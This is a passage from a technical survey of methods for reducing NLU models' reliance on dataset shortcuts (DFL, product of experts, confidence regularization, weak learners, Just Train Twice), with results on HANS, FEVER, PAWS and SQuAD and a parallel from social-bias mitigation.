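| Constituent | 99.0 / 20.1 | 90.9 / 50.2 | 97.2 / 36.1 |
| Average | 98.4 / 25.4 | 90.0 / 48.5 | 96.0 / 36.6 |

DFL's overall gain of 7.4 points combines a 23-point gain on non-entailment with an 8-point loss on entailment. PoE gained 11 points on non-entailment and lost 2 on entailment. On a test set with only non-entailment examples, DFL's gain would have been the full 23 points. The hard sets are closer to that design because they don't penalise a model for discounting a cue too heavily.

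The balance between the two labels also depends on more than the objective. Clark and colleagues' PoE model, trained with the same formula, scored 64.7% on entailment and 71.2% on non-entailment, yet its overall score was only 1.6 points higher than PoE's here. The two groups used different bias-only models and orders of training.

Separate runs of the same method differ in a similar way. Over four runs, the standard deviation of DFL's overall score is only 0.2 points, but it is 9.2 for accuracy on constituent non-entailment and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the three entailment scores. Runs that did better on non-entailment must therefore have done worse on entailment, so how readily a model predicts entailment varies from run to run. This matters when someone trains a single model and uses it on data where one label is much more common.

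The model also keeps part of the shortcut. With DFL, it got only 24.3% of the subsequence non-entailment examples right, although the bias-only model had a feature for this heuristic. This could be because MNLI has too few counterexamples, and re-weighting can give existing examples more weight but cannot add new ones. McCoy and colleagues' counts imply that only about 14 training pairs contradict the subsequence heuristic without also contradicting the constituent heuristic.

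### Transfer to twelve other datasets

To test whether debiasing also helps on data not designed around the model's shortcut, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on twelve other datasets. They mapped SNLI's three labels onto those of each target dataset. For QQP, for example, duplicate questions count as entailment and all other pairs as neutral.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) predicted that debiasing should most improve results on target datasets whose hypotheses contain no cues to the label, or different cues from those in the training data. It compared hypothesis-only classifiers on many of the same datasets, and most of the second column below comes from its findings. The MNLI entries follow Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

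| Target dataset | Hypothesis cues | Cross-entropy | DFL gain | PoE gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | None found | 57.05 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| AddOneRTE | None found | 87.34 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DPR | None found | 49.50 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| MPE | None found | 69.50 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| SPR | Very different from SNLI | 59.85 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| SciTail | Different from SNLI | 67.64 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| FN+ | Not classified here | 53.16 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
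| JOCI | Not classified here | 50.06 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| GLUE diagnostic | Not classified here | 54.08 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| QQP | Not classified here | 67.78 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| MNLI matched | Similar to SNLI | 74.40 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| MNLI mismatched | Similar to SNLI | 73.98 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Both objectives improved on cross-entropy for ten of the twelve targets. MNLI was the exception, as expected, since its hypothesis cues resemble SNLI's and remain useful. PoE's largest gains came on SPR and SciTail, whose cues differ from SNLI's. It gained at most 0.6 points on the four datasets without noticeable cues. This supports only half of the prediction. It also fits the illustration, where debiasing helps more on a test set on which A fails than on one on which A is random.

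The pattern was less regular with InferSent as the main model. DFL improved ten of the twelve scores and PoE improved nine. Accuracy on SPR rose from 41.3% to 48.0% with DFL and 50.5% with PoE. PoE lost 1.1 points on SciTail, where it had gained 3.8 with BERT. The earlier methods in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* also failed to improve results on SciTail.

These results should be discounted more than those of the single-shortcut tests, because the strength of debiasing was tuned for each target, and cross-entropy has no such setting to tune. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reasoned that the right amount of debiasing depends on how much of SNLI's bias a target shares, so they used each target's development set to choose $\gamma$ for DFL, and a similar strength setting $\alpha$ for PoE, from seven values between 0.4 and 5. For MNLI and the GLUE diagnostic set, they had to use a related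 development set.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection helps a BERT model with no debiasing. Choosing the model on each target's development set instead of MNLI's raised accuracy from 54.2% to 55.2% on SICK and from 66.1% to 67.3% on SciTail. DFL gained 0.9 points on SICK and 1.7 on SciTail. The training data differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of a one-point gain could come from the selection. PoE's 3.8-point gain on SciTail is harder to explain this way.

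The advantage disappeared without tuning on the targets. All six of Liu and colleagues' single-shortcut models scored slightly below ordinary BERT on the general datasets, averaging 56.6 to 57.9 against its 58.0. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) repeats the transfer test with a different debiasing method but also selects models on each target's development set, so its gains may also depend on tuning to the targets.

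### A parallel in work on social bias

Research on social bias, which concerns stereotypes about groups of people, has found a similar problem with narrow corrections. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, applied four methods to ten language models with between one and seven billion parameters. None of the methods re-weights training examples. All four work on a model that has already finished training:

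- Logit Steering finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it at the second-to-last layer.
- Activation Patching removes the same direction at each of the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes a small part of the model's weights.
- Prompt Debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

Each run targeted gender, profession, race or religion, and Chand and colleagues then measured all four. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. Its combined score is

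$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is the percentage of examples on which the model gives at least one of the two relevant continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one. SS is the percentage on which it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the other relevant continuation, with 50 as the ideal.

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the 160 runs. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements on untargeted biases. Runs targeting race, for example, lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points. BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes on the targeted bias most often, in 72.5% of its runs, but its effects also varied most between models.

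The outcome resembles that of re-weighting more than the cause does. Re-weighting does not change the statistics of an independent shortcut, whereas Chand and colleagues attribute their side effects to overlapping representations, so that removing a direction for race also disturbs what the model has learned about religion or professions. Part of the harm they count is a loss of coherence rather than more stereotyping, since either lowers the combined score. The figures for religion are the least certain because they rest on only 78 examples, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

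## Keeping accuracy on ordinary examples, 2020 onward

The objectives of 2019 and 2020 all reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut solves, and most of them lower accuracy on ordinary data. DFL, for example, lowered InferSent's accuracy on SNLI by more than ten points. From 2020, researchers looked for ways to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without this drop in accuracy.

### The lost training signal

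A model can still learn the task from a biased example. "The woman is not sleeping" contradicts "The woman is asleep", and the word "not" is enough to guess the label. But the model should also learn from this pair that being asleep and not sleeping are incompatible. PoE and DFL shrink the pair's gradient almost to zero, so the main model learns to ignore "not" but also learns little about "asleep".

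Clark and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that their approach "effectively reduces the amount of training data", because the main model has less need to solve whatever the bias-only model already solves. They thought an ideal method would block the shortcut and make the model solve the same examples another way, but suspected this would require control over how the model handles each example.

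They also gave a second reason for the drop in accuracy: shortcuts help on ordinary test data. Removing a shortcut also removes the accuracy that came from it, unless the model finds another way to solve those examples, but the loss caused by a lack of training signal is unnecessary.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT on MNLI, using PoE to counter word-overlap bias, and found that most of the drop in ordinary accuracy came from examples that the bias-only model solves. When they put the bias-only model back into the product at test time, ordinary accuracy returned to BERT's usual level, but so did the poor performance on HANS. They concluded that PoE had given the main model too little incentive to learn from these examples. The same result would be expected if the missing accuracy had come from the shortcut. A better test is whether a different objective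 can keep the ordinary accuracy and still improve on HANS.

### Confidence regularization

The objective that Utama and colleagues proposed for this, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target that the main model learns. It has four steps:

1. Train a teacher, a model with the same architecture as the main model, with ordinary cross-entropy, and record the probability $t_{i,j}$ it gives to each label $j$ on each training example $i$.
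2. Train a bias-only model and record $\beta_i$, the probability it gives to the correct label.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities, more strongly where $\beta_i$ is high.
4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

Training one model on another's probabilities is called knowledge distillation, or self-distillation when the two have the same architecture. The new part is the third step, which uses the scaling function

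$$q_{i,j} = \frac{t_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_{k} t_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}}$$

Here $q_{i,j}$ is the new target for label $j$, and the sum runs over all the labels. The main model then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and its own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_{j} q_{i,j}\,\log p_{i,j}$$

Suppose that the teacher and the bias-only model both give the correct label 0.9, and that the teacher gives each of the other two labels 0.05. The exponent is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Since $0.9^{0.1} = 0.990$ and $0.05^{0.1} = 0.741$, the target for the correct label is

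$$\frac{0.990}{0.990 + 0.741 + 0.741} = 0.40$$

and the target for each of the others is 0.30. The main model should still prefer the correct label, but only slightly. The table shows how the target changes with $\beta$ for the same teacher.

| Bias-only probability for the correct label | Target, correct label | Target, each other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (biased example) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 (no information) | 0.77 | 0.11 |
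| 0.05 (counter-bias example) | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The scaling multiplies the teacher's log-odds between any two labels by $1-\beta$, so it never changes the labels' order. A main model that fits the targets perfectly therefore predicts the same label as the teacher on every training example. PoE does not guarantee this. Suppose the correct label has probability 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, both given the full input and according to the bias-only model. An ideal main model trained with PoE then assigns one third to every label.

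The shortcut becomes weaker because the main model is trained on low-confidence targets for examples that contain it. For example, 83% of the FEVER claims with "did not" are refuted. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on all of these claims. The target for refuted is then 0.45 on the refuted claims and 0.06 on the others, or 0.38 on average. A main model given only the phrase would assign refuted a probability of 0.38, close to the one third it would assign if the phrase were uninformative. Under Reweight, that probability would be 0.48. If the teacher's confidence is 0.99 instead of 0.9, however, the average target rises to 0.46, so the shortcut is weakened less.

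Another weakness is that the correct label affects the loss only through the teacher and $\beta$. If the teacher follows the shortcut on a counter-bias example and gets it wrong, $\beta$ is low, so the scaling leaves the teacher's mistake almost unchanged. This should be rare on training examples, which the teacher has already fitted. An advantage is that the method has no strength setting, like $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, that could be tuned on a challenge set.

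### Results on the three tasks

Utama and colleagues compared confidence regularization with PoE and Learned-Mixin +H, using BERT and the same bias-only models throughout. They ran each experiment five times. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on ordinary development data and then on the challenge set.

| Objective | MNLI / HANS | MNLI / MNLI matched hard | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
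| Cross-entropy | 84.3 / 61.1 | 84.3 / 76.8 | 85.8 / 57.9 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 84.0 / 64.9 | 80.5 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 60.4 |
| PoE | 82.8 / 69.2 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 61.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 / 69.1 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 86.4 / 60.5 |

On HANS, confidence regularization matched PoE's gain of 8 points with no loss on MNLI, where PoE lost 1.5. This is the best evidence that PoE's loss was avoidable. On the other two challenge sets, confidence regularization kept its accuracy on ordinary examples but gained less than PoE, 1.5 points against 3.0 on the hard set and 2.6 against 3.8 on FEVER-Symmetric. On a second version of FEVER-Symmetric, it scored 66.2% and PoE scored 65.5%. The phrase weights of Schuster and colleagues, which need no bias-only model, did about as well on FEVER, with 85.5% on ordinary data, 61.7% on the first symmetric set and 66.5% on the second.

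It is uncertain how much PoE lowers accuracy on ordinary examples. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who used other bias-only models and joint training, it never lowered BERT's accuracy by more than half a point. So part of the loss that confidence regularization avoids may come from the version of PoE that Utama and colleagues used as a baseline.

The gain on HANS also came with the over-correction seen with earlier objectives. On the subsequence part, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 43.0% on non-entailment examples, but only from 52.7% to 66.5% on the part as a whole. This implies that accuracy on entailment examples fell from nearly 100% to roughly 90%.

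The third task, paraphrase identification, went less well. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

| Objective | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, non-paraphrases | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| PoE | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

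Confidence regularization lost 3.4 points on ordinary paraphrases and 1.0 on non-paraphrases. PoE lost 7.6 points on ordinary paraphrases but improved much more on PAWS. Assuming the PAWS test set has the same share of paraphrases as PAWS-QQP as a whole (31.3%), overall accuracy on it was about 37% for cross-entropy, 42% for confidence regularization and 57% for PoE. All three are below the 69% that a model would get by never answering "paraphrase".

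Utama and colleagues traced this to the strength of the shortcut in QQP. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training pairs, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with only 12% in MNLI. With two labels, a teacher that gives the correct label 0.9, and $\beta = 0.8$, the target for that label is 0.61. On over half of QQP, the main model therefore learns from targets close to 50/50, which lose most of the signal the method was supposed to preserve.

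Adding more counterexamples to the training data helped. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs and tested on the remaining 10,000, confidence regularization reached 77.05% accuracy, compared with 71.63% for cross-entropy. PoE classified 93% of the non-paraphrases correctly, but its accuracy on paraphrases fell sharply.

Confidence regularization removed the loss of accuracy that debiasing causes on ordinary examples in MNLI and FEVER, to within the variation between runs, and reduced it in QQP. However, it corrected the bias less on most of the challenge sets. The loss seems to return when a shortcut works on most of the data, which is also when debiasing matters most.

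### The contribution of distillation

PoE and Learned-Mixin +H had no teacher in this comparison, so some of the advantage could come from distillation. Utama and colleagues tested this on MNLI and HANS by removing one part of the method at a time. In one version, the main model learned from the teacher's unscaled probabilities. In the other, it learned from the original labels, with each example weighted by the scaled probability of its correct label.

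| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without scaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Weights from the scaled probabilities | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Distillation alone accounts for 3.3 points of the 8-point gain on HANS, even though it uses no information about the shortcut. It also raises ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points, but the scaling cancels that increase. Confidence regularization therefore scores 0.3 points lower on ordinary examples than distillation alone, a difference within the noise. Distilling the teacher into a PoE model would have been a fairer baseline.

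The flattened targets also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On MNLI's matched development set, it was 9.0 for cross-entropy, 9.9 for Learned-Mixin +H, 7.7 for PoE and 5.4 for confidence regularization. The methods ranked the same on the mismatched set. BERT is usually over-confident, so any method that softens its targets is likely to help. Utama and colleagues don't report the error for self-distillation alone, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the scaling.

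### Do models use the shortcut on biased examples?

All of these objectives treat an example as suspect if the bias-only model can solve it, which assumes that the main model would solve it the same way. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They compared a main model, BERT with ordinary training, to two bias-only models: a BERT classifier that reads only the hypothesis or claim, and TinyBERT, a very small network that reads both texts.

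They looked only at "easy" validation examples, which both models classify correctly. These made up 55% to 67% of the data. For each example, they deleted one word or word piece at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell:

$$e_f(x_{ij}) = f(x_i)_{y_i} - f(x_i \setminus \{x_{ij}\})_{y_i}$$

This gives each model a list of effects, one per word. A low cosine similarity between the two lists means the models relied on different words. To set the threshold, the two researchers labelled 1,000 examples by hand, judging from the lists whether the models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 87.5% to 90% of the examples they both labelled, and cosine similarity separated the two categories well.

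On MNLI, the main model relied on different evidence from each of the two bias-only models in 32% of the easy examples. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI example whose hypothesis contained "never", the bias-only model relied almost entirely on that word, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

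Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that discounting examples wastes training data when BERT uses its own evidence on them rather than the bias-only model's cues. In three of the four comparisons (both on FEVER, and the one with the hypothesis-only model on MNLI), BERT was more likely to use its own evidence on entailed or supported examples, while on contradictions it mostly used the same cues as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest a milder discount for supported claims in FEVER.

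BERT behaved like the bias-only model on most of the easy examples, which weakens the finding. Amirkhani and Pilehvar also note that a model relying on different words may just be using a different shortcut. Their manual check shows that the similarity score summarises the word effects well, but it does not show that deleting words reveals how a model reaches its decision. They did not train a model with a new objective, so they give no figure for how many points a more selective discount would recover.

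### Calibrating the bias-only model

A discount can also be wrong because the bias-only model misjudges how reliable the shortcut is. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* links this to the loss of ordinary accuracy. With two equally common labels, let $\hat y$ be the label that the full evidence supports. An ideal PoE model chooses the other label exactly when

$$b_{\hat y}(x) > P(\hat y \mid x)$$

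For example, suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.85 given the full evidence and 0.83 given the shortcut alone. With a calibrated bias-only model, the main model's ratios are $0.85/0.83 = 1.02$ for contradiction and $0.15/0.17 = 0.88$ against it, so it still predicts contradiction. If the bias-only model is over-confident and gives contradiction a probability of 0.90, the ratios are 0.94 and 1.50, and the main model gets the example wrong.

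The remedy adds a calibrator between the two training stages to correct the bias-only model's probabilities. In the experiments, the calibrator was either temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration. Temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by a single learned number, which changes its confidence but never its preferred label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log probabilities and can also change the preferred label. The table shows the effect on PoE with BERT, averaged over five runs, with ordinary accuracy followed by challenge-set accuracy.

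| Bias-only model and challenge set | Cross-entropy | PoE, uncalibrated | PoE, temperature | PoE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, HANS | 84.2 / 61.2 | 82.8 / 68.1 | 83.9 / 69.1 | 84.1 / 70.7 |
| Hypothesis, MNLI mismatched hard | 84.2 / 76.8 | 83.2 / 79.4 | 82.9 / 79.6 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
| Claim, FEVER-Symmetric | 87.1 / 56.5 | 84.0 / 62.0 | 82.0 / 63.3 | 87.1 / 65.9 |

For overlap bias, calibrating the bias-only model reduced PoE's accuracy loss on ordinary examples from 1.4 points to 0.3 with temperature scaling and to 0.1 with Dirichlet calibration. The gain on HANS did not shrink, which suggests that calibration did not recover this accuracy by weakening the debiasing. A very high temperature would do so, because it would make the bias-only model's probabilities uniform and reduce PoE to cross-entropy.

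The hypothesis-only model was under-confident before calibration. Calibration made it more confident, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell slightly, as the inequality predicts. So calibration reduces the accuracy lost to debiasing only when the bias-only model is over-confident.

Dirichlet calibration produced the larger gains, but besides correcting confidence, it raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9% and the claim-only model's from 60.6% to 62.7%, so the main model trained against a better model of the shortcut. Temperature scaling changes only confidence, and its gains on the three challenge sets were only 1.0, 0.2 and 1.3 points. The gain on HANS could be chance, since scores there varied by about 3 points between runs. The 1.1-point recovery on ordinary MNLI data is more reliable because those scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The full recovery on FEVER is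 harder to interpret because its development set has a different mix of labels from its training set.

Calibration lowered Learned-Mixin +H's accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. The theory does not cover this objective because its $g(x)$ is learned. The experiments also left out confidence regularization, which uses the bias-only model's probability as an exponent and could suffer from the same errors.

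### Question answering in 2026

Confidence regularization is still in use. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (Wang and Lee, 2026) applied it to ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from 2020, on the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD. The answer to a SQuAD question is a stretch of the passage, so the teacher produces one set of probabilities for the answer's first word and another for its last, and the method flattens both.

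Wang and Lee took precomputed bias weights from earlier work rather than training the bias-only models themselves. A weight equals the bias model's probability for the answer's start or end word if its prediction is correct, and zero otherwise. By this measure, 61.9% of SQuAD's examples are biased.

Wang and Lee tested on ordinary SQuAD data and on AddSent and AddOneSent, two versions of Adversarial SQuAD. They then added teachers from other datasets, starting with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and later TriviaQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions. The table gives F1, then the percentage of exact matches.

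| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, SQuAD only | 85.9 / 78.1 | 59.4 / 52.8 | 69.1 / 62.5 |
| Debiased, SQuAD only | 86.5 / 79.0 | 60.4 / 53.5 | 70.4 / 63.1 |
| Debiased, two datasets | 86.8 / 78.9 | 61.3 / 55.0 | 70.9 / 64.1 |
| Debiased, five datasets | 87.4 / 79.9 | 62.0 / 55.0 | 71.5 / 64.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary examples rose in every version, whereas PoE had lowered F1 on SQuAD by about 2 points in Clark and colleagues' experiments with an older model. But the gains on the adversarial sets were small, at 1.0 and 1.3 points of F1 when SQuAD was the only training data. The remaining gains came with more training data from other sources.

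Wang and Lee do not compare their results with distillation alone, which had produced over a third of the gain on HANS in 2020 and could explain a one-point improvement here. They also do not report how much results varied between runs. In a sample of 100 errors by the original model on the adversarial sets, they attributed 61 to matching words between question and passage. Debiasing corrected 7 of the 100 errors, including 4 of those 61. They rechecked only questions that the original model had got wrong, so the count leaves out any new errors by the debiased model.

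## Finding biased examples without naming the bias, 2020 onward

Every bias-only model described so far requires someone to identify the shortcut first. For example, a person has to notice that "not" is associated with contradiction before training a classifier on the hypothesis alone, and a new dataset may have shortcuts that nobody has noticed. From 2020, researchers replaced the hand-built model with a weak learner, which usually reads the full input but is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn much besides shortcuts. They then used its probabilities in Reweight, PoE or a similar objective, as before.

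### What networks learn first

The approach assumes that a network learns shortcuts before the rest of the task, and that a weak learner gets examples right only by using shortcuts.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, planted a cue in MNLI to test what BERT learns first. They added a digit standing for one of the labels to 30% of the hypotheses. In different versions of the data, the digit matched the correct label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of those cases. During training, they measured BERT's accuracy on two test sets, one where the digit was always right and one where it was always wrong. In fewer than 10,000 steps, accuracy rose to 100% on the first and dropped to almost 0% on the second.

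A digit that names the label is about as simple as a shortcut can be. A network may take longer to learn word overlap, because it requires comparing two sentences. The experiment also does not test the converse, which is the subject of the main objection to weak learners.

### A model trained on a small sample

Utama and colleagues built their weak learner by training a copy of BERT on a small random sample, either 2,000 MNLI pairs for three epochs or 500 QQP pairs for four. They then ran it on the remaining training examples and used its predicted probabilities in place of the bias-only model's in Reweight, PoE and confidence regularization.

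Utama and colleagues trained the weak learner for several epochs on a small sample, which made it more confident than the simpler option of stopping an ordinary training run early. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of the model's probabilities were near 0.4, barely above one third, so Reweight would have given nearly every example the same weight. They chose the sample size and number of epochs without a challenge set, aiming for a weak learner that was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training examples and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

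A model with 65% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.95 is badly calibrated. Under Reweight, an example would keep about 5% of its loss if this model is right and about 97% if it is wrong, so the 35% of examples it gets wrong would carry about 90% of the total weight. This is close to deleting every example the weak learner solves, which ruined BERT's accuracy in He and colleagues' experiments. Over-confidence also harms PoE by pushing the main model away from answers that are usually right.

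Utama and colleagues therefore soften the weak learner's probabilities as training goes on, which they call annealing. At step $t$ of $T$, they raise each probability to a power that falls from 1 to a minimum $a$, and rescale:

$$b^{(t)}_j = \frac{b_j^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_k^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-(1-a)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

With $a = 0.8$, the value used throughout, a probability of 0.95 for the correct label falls to 0.90 by the end, so the example's weight under Reweight doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. With $a = 0$, the probabilities end up uniform and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

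The table compares weak learners with bias-only models built for word overlap. It shows accuracy on MNLI and HANS and F1 on the non-paraphrases in PAWS. Most results for the overlap models come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

| Objective | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 84.5 | 61.5 | 17.6 |
| Reweight | Overlap | 83.5 | 69.2 | 51.2 |
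| Reweight | Weak learner | 81.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| Reweight | Weak learner, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 61.8 |
| PoE | Overlap | 83.0 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| PoE | Weak learner | 80.7 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| PoE | Weak learner, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| Confidence regularization | Overlap | 84.3 | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularization | Weak learner | 83.9 | 67.7 | 33.1 |
| Confidence regularization | Weak learner, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 28.7 |

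On HANS, the weak learner did about as well as a model designed around the overlap heuristics, although it was not itself designed to detect overlap. It reduced performance more on ordinary data. With PoE, the weak learner lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the overlap model. It also lowered F1 on ordinary QQP paraphrases from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 for the overlap model. Annealing recovered about a third of each loss.

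Annealing also shows that a model can still learn a shortcut near the end of training, after training against it for most of the run. When Utama and colleagues lowered $a$ on QQP, the improvement on PAWS shrank, and at $a = 0$ it disappeared.

### A smaller network

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues limited the weak learner's size instead of its data. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI, then trained BERT in a PoE with it. In a variant, they added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss with a weight of 0.3, so that examples the weak learner solves still contribute to training. The table gives average accuracy over six runs.

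| Model and objective | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI matched hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, cross-entropy | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT, cross-entropy | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT, PoE | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| BERT, PoE and cross-entropy | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

TinyBERT follows the overlap heuristics almost always. To see what else it had learned, Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43%, it had predicted entailment for a pair with at least five words in common. These two shortcuts, which researchers had documented for years, account for 86% of the errors. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction, a pattern that nobody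 had built a bias-only model for.

The effect on BERT was less even than this breakdown suggests. PoE doubled accuracy on HANS's non-entailment examples but did not improve it on the hard set, which tests hypothesis cues such as negation. On reading comprehension, PoE lowered F1 on SQuAD from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised it on AddSent by only 0.9. Adding cross-entropy raised F1 to 86.5 on SQuAD and 56.8 on AddSent. Sanh and colleagues suspect that on SQuAD the weak learner picks up useful information as well as shortcuts, so removing both hurts performance.

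They also varied the weak learner's size from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailment examples rose to 97%. But with the largest weak learner, BERT got only 3% of the entailment examples right and scored 28% on MNLI, below random guessing. A weak learner this accurate leaves little training signal except on the examples it gets wrong, and the main model appears to have learned to predict different labels from the weak learner's.

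### Up-weighting an early model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used only the weak learner's errors and ignored its probabilities. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model with ordinary cross-entropy and stop after a set number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model from the start, repeating each example in $E$ a fixed number of times, $\lambda_{up}$.

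The second model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{JTT} = -\lambda_{up}\sum_{i \in E}\log p_{i,y_i} \;-\; \sum_{i \notin E}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Examples that the early model gets right keep their full loss, so this method is similar to deleting them but milder. Early stopping matters because a model trained for long enough fits every example and leaves the error set empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this overfitting as one way the first stage can fail.

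Liu and colleagues measured success by worst-group accuracy. For MNLI, they split the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. BERT-style classifiers do worst on neutral pairs with a negation, which make up about 1% of the training data. Just Train Twice raised accuracy on this group from 67.9% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and an average of 81.4%. Just Train Twice thus achieved about half of Group DRO's worst-group gain on MNLI, and an average of 75% of it across two text and two image datasets.

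The composition of the error set explains the weaker result on MNLI. The set contained 67.1% of the worst group's examples, but they made up only 2.2% of the set. These figures imply that the error set held about 30% of the training data. The method worked better on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. The worst group, water birds on land, made up 19.1% of the error set there, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

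### Weights learned in a minimax game

Just Train Twice fixes its weights before the final model starts training. In *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2023) instead had an auxiliary model set the weights while the main model learns. The two models have opposite aims:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\sum_i w_i(\phi)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the main model's loss on example $i$, $\theta$ its parameters, and $\phi$ the parameters of the auxiliary model, which produces the weights $w_i$. The auxiliary model raises the total weighted loss by giving more weight to parts of the input space where the main model does badly, and the main model lowers it by improving there. Training requires neither a description of the shortcut nor the mistakes of a separate weak learner.

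Weights that follow the current loss can be unstable. Liu and colleagues tested a related method, CVaR DRO, which trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. It raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by 0.1 points. They also made their own method more like CVaR DRO by recomputing its error set during training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10. An auxiliary model may avoid some of this instability, since it has to assign similar weights to similar inputs and can't easily single out one mislabelled pair. Korakakis and Vlachos report that their method consistently outperformed other techniques on adversarial test sets for three NLI datasets and kept ordinary accuracy high.

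Researchers have tried using other signs to identify counter-bias examples. *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025) lists predictions that flip during training and predictions that vary between pruned copies of a network.

### BLIND: applying DFL to social bias

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) applied the debiased focal loss to social bias, meaning that a model works less well for one group of people than for another. They treat this as a special case of shortcut learning. For example, a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a biography may use gender as a shortcut. Unlike most earlier methods, BLIND does not require gender or race labels for the training examples.

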